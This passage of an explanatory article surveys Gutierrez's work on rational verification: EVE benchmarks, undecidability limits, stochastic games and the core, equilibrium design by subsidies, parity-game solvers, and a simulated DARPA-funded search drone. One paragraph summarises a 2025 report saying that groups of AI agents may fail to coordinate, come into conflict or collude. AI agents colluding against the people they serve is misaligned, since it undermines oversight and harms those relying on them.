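E-Nash and A-Nash took longer, and EVE exceeded the time limit on both with seven servers. It did better on a voting protocol that controls access to shared data. With eight players, EVE took about 167, 486 and 747 seconds on the three questions, while the other two tools timed out.

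The comparison is fairest for Non-Emptiness, because PRALINE and MCMAS do not directly support E-Nash or A-Nash. The researchers had to give the two tools larger games, with two extra players, for those problems. PRALINE was nearly as fast as EVE on enlarged versions of the three-player counterexample, taking about 790 seconds on a 50-state game that took EVE 656. But it reported no equilibrium where EVE found one, because its strategies depend only on states.

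In a third test, two robots had to reach opposite corners of a grid with randomly placed obstacles. Each robot had to move at every step, so it could wait for the other only by going back and forth between free squares. EVE checked whether some equilibrium avoided a collision. On seven-by-seven grids, it took an average of 18 seconds to decide whether any equilibrium existed and 49 seconds to look for a safe one.

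### The limits of the algorithms

These systems are small, and the results support the objection that large ones are too hard to check. Gutierrez and colleagues chose the two protocols to measure speed and did not present them as important problems for multi-agent research. They found that EVE spends most of its time translating the goals and the system description into a parity game, and that the remaining steps are fairly quick.

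Simpler goals, such as those in the 2019 paper, are therefore the most direct response. They take less computation to translate, but a short description can still expand into a huge number of states. In the gossip protocol, each additional server doubles that number.

In *Local Equilibria in Logic-Based Multi-Player Games* (2018), Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues proposed looking for the largest groups of agents that can be in equilibrium, even if the whole system cannot. This can give useful information about part of a system, but it does not predict what all the agents will do together.

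Some extensions have no general algorithm. Abate and colleagues report that the problem is undecidable with three or more agents if each agent sees only some of the variables. This is a serious limitation because real agents rarely see everything.

Brice found similar difficulties for other kinds of goal. His problem of finding a Nash equilibrium with payoffs in given ranges is undecidable for energy games, in which players must keep a resource from running out. For games in which later rewards count for less, it is at least as hard as a problem whose decidability was open when he wrote. It is also undecidable if players can randomise and want to maximise their expected payoff, but Brice proved that it becomes NP-complete if all players are extremely risk-averse.

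## Monash and Sussex: chance, incentives and autonomous drones

EVE is built for systems in which the players' choices completely determine what happens next. But many systems also depend on chance, because networks lose messages at random and sensors make errors. At Monash, Gutierrez and his co-authors extended rational verification to such systems.

### Games with chance

In a **concurrent stochastic game**, all players choose their actions at the same time, and their combined choice determines the probability of each possible next state. Players can also choose actions at random. Once every player has a strategy, each LTL formula has a definite probability of holding.

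*Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sender and a receiver transferring several blocks of data over an unreliable network. Each wants the transfer to finish eventually with probability one. A block can get through only if both are communicating, and even then the network may lose it. After a loss, they have to start again from the first block.

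If both always communicate, they achieve this, because they can keep trying until a whole sequence gets through. This is a Nash equilibrium. Both staying idle forever is also an equilibrium, because neither can transfer anything alone. So for the property "the data eventually arrives", the answer to E-Nash is yes and the answer to A-Nash is no.

The idle equilibrium would not be stable if the sender and receiver could make a binding agreement. The **core** consists of the outcomes from which no group of players can profitably break away together. Here, a group can break away if all its members are failing and they have a joint strategy that achieves all their goals whatever the other players do. The idle sender and receiver form such a group, so their equilibrium is not in the core. In every core outcome, the data arrives with probability one.

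The core is never empty under this definition. From any choice of strategies, if a group of failing players can break away, its members then succeed whatever the others do, so they still succeed if another group breaks away later. Each departure increases the number of players who are sure to succeed, so the departures must eventually stop, and they stop at an outcome in the core. Whether these games always have a Nash equilibrium was still open in 2021.

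The core also avoids the problem that merging bisimilar states causes for Nash equilibria. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023), which Gutierrez wrote with Kowara, Kraus, Steeples and Wooldridge, reports that the core carries over between bisimilar systems in games without chance. However, the definition is very cautious, because it assumes that a group does not deviate if outsiders could stop it, even if only by sacrificing their own goals.

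Gutierrez and colleagues proved that E-Nash and A-Nash remain 2EXPTIME-complete in games with chance, as are the corresponding problems for the core. Checking an LTL property for a single agent in a random environment is already this hard, so adding other self-interested agents does not raise the complexity class.

Chance makes it harder to check whether given strategies form an equilibrium. The problem is PSPACE-complete without chance and 2EXPTIME-complete with it, because the algorithm has to work out how well each player could do in a random environment. The 2021 paper contains algorithms but no software, and EVE did not support probabilities at the time.

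### Maximising the chance of success

These results are **qualitative**: they concern only whether a probability is one or above zero. Suppose the sender and receiver have to transfer ten blocks and both always communicate. They need about 19 rounds on average if the network loses one block in ten, and more than 10²⁰ if it loses 99 in 100, but the qualitative answer is the same in both cases.

The players' preferences are equally coarse. A player that wants to succeed with probability one gains nothing by raising its chance from 10% to 90%, so it may have no reason to make an obvious improvement.

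In *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals* (2024), Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues instead assume that each player maximises its probability of success. They ask whether some equilibrium satisfies a given property with probability one, allowing only strategies that do not randomise. No algorithm can answer this in general, even for three players who take turns, whereas an earlier proof needed nine players.

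Their proof turns any simple program with two counters into a game. One player runs the program and represents each counter's value by how many times it goes round a loop. Each trip changes the other two players' chances of success, and if any count is wrong, one of them will gain by leaving the game. The first player can therefore win with probability one in equilibrium exactly when the program runs forever, which no algorithm can decide for every program.

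The problem becomes PSPACE-complete if the players have no memory, or only a limited amount. But limiting memory can remove equilibria. In a two-player example from the paper, player 2 has no chance of success in any memoryless equilibrium, while an equilibrium with a little memory gives each player a one-in-three chance. Checking whether given finite-memory strategies form an equilibrium remains decidable in every version that Hyland and colleagues studied.

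Rajasekaran and Vardi (2025), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, independently studied games that end after a fixed number of steps and in which each player maximises its chance of reaching one of its target states. These games always have an equilibrium, which one can find by working backwards from the last step, so the researchers asked how hard it is to check whether given strategies form an equilibrium.

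They found that checking for a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. Checking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium needs only polynomial memory, even though subgame perfection is a stricter requirement. Rajasekaran and Vardi explain that the subgame-perfect check can run largely in parallel, while parts of the Nash check have to run in sequence.

They also argue that qualitative goals let researchers analyse games with chance using the same techniques as games without it. Gutierrez and his co-authors had written in 2021 that they needed several new constructions. Both descriptions are partly right. The 2021 algorithm follows the same plan as EVE, finding the states from which the other players can stop each failing player. But EVE's last step looks for a single run, while the 2021 algorithm's last step looks for a joint strategy in a random environment,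 and the strategies may need infinite memory.

When players maximise their chance of success, the analysis depends on the exact transition probabilities, which engineers usually have to estimate. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, allow each probability to lie anywhere in an interval and look for strategies that form an equilibrium whatever the true values are. Such strategies may not exist, even if the game has an equilibrium for each set of values. He and Parker added their method to PRISM-games, a model checker for stochastic games, and tested it on large examples.

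Hammond, the second author of the 2021 paper, was then a doctoral student at Oxford. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, he names Wooldridge, Alessandro Abate and Gutierrez as his supervisors. The University of Oxford's page *Lewis Hammond* lists him as research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published a report in 2025 with him as lead author.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. The idle sender and receiver are a small example of a coordination failure. Gutierrez is not among the report's 44 authors, so the report is not evidence of his views on AI risk.

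### Changing the incentives

If rational verification reveals bad equilibria, a designer may be able to change them. In **equilibrium design**, an outsider called the principal offers extra rewards, within a budget, to try to make the equilibria satisfy a temporal property. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues introduced the problem in *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (2019), while Gutierrez was at Oxford. The same four researchers published an extended version, *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*, in 2023.

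The players have mean-payoff goals, and the principal can add a whole-number subsidy for any player in any state. **Weak implementation** means that at least one equilibrium satisfies the property after the principal adds subsidies. **Strong implementation** also requires every equilibrium to satisfy it.

Suppose a single agent earns 1 per step in state A and 0 in state B, and can stay or switch at every step. The principal wants it to visit B infinitely often. With only one player, an equilibrium is a strategy that achieves the highest possible average payoff. Strategies in this model have finite memory, so every run eventually repeats a cycle. Without a subsidy, the agent averages 1 by staying in A, and any cycle that includes B averages less, so no equilibrium visits B infinitely often.

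A subsidy of 1 on B makes both states worth 1, so every strategy averages 1 and is an equilibrium. Some equilibria visit B infinitely often and others never do, so this is a weak implementation. A subsidy of 2 makes B worth 2, and the agent can average 2 only by eventually staying in B for good. Every equilibrium then satisfies the property, so this is a strong implementation.

The restriction to finite memory affects the case without a subsidy. An agent with infinite memory could visit B at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, which is infinitely often but so rarely that its average would still be 1.

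The budget limits the sum of the subsidies attached to states, however often the agent collects them. The subsidy of 2 therefore uses 2 units of the budget, although the agent receives it at nearly every step for ever. This is reasonable if the principal is adjusting numerical rewards inside software, but if the principal were paying real money, the total would keep growing.

The table shows the complexity of deciding whether the budget is sufficient.

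| Property | Weak implementation | Strong implementation |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if an algorithm could solve any NP problem in a single step. The weak results match those for E-Nash with mean-payoff goals, so finding suitable subsidies is in no harder a complexity class than checking the original game. The algorithm guesses the subsidies and the threats that sustain an equilibrium, then looks for a run that satisfies the property.

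The extended version includes an example with two delivery robots on a grid three squares wide and two high. Each robot travels back and forth between its own pair of opposite corners and can take a shortest route through either of the two middle squares. Each move subtracts 1 from a robot's payoff and each delivery adds 3, so a robot averages ½ per move by either route. In some equilibria, both robots repeatedly enter the same middle square at the same time.

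The principal can prevent this by giving each robot one extra unit whenever it makes a delivery through its assigned middle square. A robot that always uses this route now averages 1, more than it can get any other way. If the two robots have different assigned squares, they do not keep meeting in any equilibrium.

The extended version also covers the players' welfare. The principal can require a minimum total payoff or a minimum payoff for the worst-off player, and neither requirement moves the main problems into a harder complexity class.

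Gutierrez and colleagues assume that the principal knows the whole game, including each agent's rewards. A mistake about those rewards can make a subsidy useless. If the agent in the two-state example really earned 3 in A, a subsidy of 2 on B would not change its behaviour.

*Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no property with a numerical payoff for the system as a whole. The principal can then try to improve even the worst equilibrium the agents might choose. The paper also distinguishes equilibrium design, which focuses mainly on the result for the system, from mechanism design, an older field in which designers also set incentives but focus mainly on the agents' own payoffs.

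Agents may also be able to change each other's incentives without a principal. Gutierrez, Hyland, Najib, Perelli and Wooldridge modelled side payments between agents with limited resources in *Endogenous Energy Reactive Modules Games* (2024). In the two-state example, a second agent that benefited from visits to B might pay the first agent to go there. Unlike a principal, the second agent is also a player, so it would pay only if that served its own goal.

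### Faster solvers for parity games

EVE finds equilibria by solving parity games, and Gutierrez has also worked on new methods for solving these games. The University of Sussex publication list includes *A Matrix-Based Approach to Parity Games* (2023), which he wrote with Aggarwal, de la Banda and Yang, and *No-Opponent-Cycle Propagators for Solving Parity Games* (2026), with Hernandez, Garcia and Tack.

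A propagator is a part of a constraint solver that rules out choices that cannot lead to a solution. The title of the 2026 paper refers to a property of parity games. A player who fixes one move for each of their positions wins exactly when the opponent cannot reach a cycle that favours the opponent. A solver can therefore reject a partial strategy as soon as it makes such a cycle unavoidable.

Faster solvers would probably speed up EVE only a little, because it spends most of its time translating goals and system descriptions into parity games. They could help more in any other verification tools where solving the game is the slow step.

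### A search drone in simulation

Gutierrez and 16 co-authors also describe NEUSIS, a system that lets a drone search for targets without a human pilot. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded it through a programme on combining neural networks with explicit rules and models. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) lists Monash among the selected teams and says that the programme will end with a live surveillance exercise. The same award supported Gutierrez's work on the 2024 paper about quantitative goals.

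He is the eleventh author of the 2024 preprint, and not a joint first or joint last author. No source describes his part in the project. NEUSIS controls a single drone and does not use equilibria, so it is not an application of rational verification.

Cai and colleagues tested the system in a simulated 500-by-500-metre neighbourhood. In each five-minute mission, the drone has to find several cars from descriptions such as "red SUV". It receives a list of areas to search and the probability that each contains a target, but does not have time to search them all. It must also stay out of forbidden zones and ignore similar cars outside the search areas. Some missions take place at night or in fog or snow.

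NEUSIS has three components:

- **GRiD** detects cars in the camera images, classifies their type and colour, and estimates their positions. It uses a large language model to write code that calls separate vision models for these tasks.
- **The world model** combines repeated sightings into probabilities. It discards impossible sightings, such as a car inside a wall, and reports a car once it is sufficiently likely to match a description.
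- **SNaC** plans the flight. It decides which areas to visit and for how long, finds routes around obstacles, and covers each area by repeatedly flying to the nearest unvisited point.

A target counts as found if the system reports it within five metres of its true position. In the preprint, NEUSIS found 61.82% of targets on average. A baseline that combined two existing tools, the vision model YOLO-World and the route planner Fields2Cover, found 29.58%. The table also gives the F1 score of the final reports, which is high only if the system finds most targets and makes few false reports.

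| Planner | Vision | World model | Targets found (%) | F1 score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields2Cover | YOLO-World | No | 29.58 | 4.40 |
| SNaC | YOLO-World | No | 31.67 | 6.17 |
| Fields2Cover | GRiD | No | 36.17 | 24.44 |
| Fields2Cover | GRiD | Yes | 36.32 | 30.56 |
| SNaC | GRiD | No | 40.27 | 41.27 |
| SNaC | GRiD | Yes | 61.82 | 52.07 |

The world model raises the share of targets found by more than 21 percentage points with SNaC, but hardly at all with the baseline planner. One likely reason is that SNaC's routes show each car from more directions, which gives the world model more evidence to combine. Cai and colleagues do not give the number of missions or a margin of error, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

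The share of targets found makes the baseline look better than it is, because YOLO-World produces many false reports, which barely lower that share. The gap in F1 scores is much larger. A journal version of the paper appeared in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in 2025, and its figures may differ from the preprint's.

Search and rescue is a possible use suggested in the preprint, but NEUSIS was tested only in simulation. The drone started with an accurate three-dimensional map of the obstacles and had accurate information about its position. On a real flight, the map might be out of date, the positioning signal might drift, and wind might push the drone off course. The simulated results cannot show how often NEUSIS would find its targets under those conditions.

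Test missions also cannot prove that the drone will never enter a forbidden zone. Model checking could in principle prove this for a mathematical model of the drone and its surroundings, but the proof would apply to a real flight only if the model were accurate.
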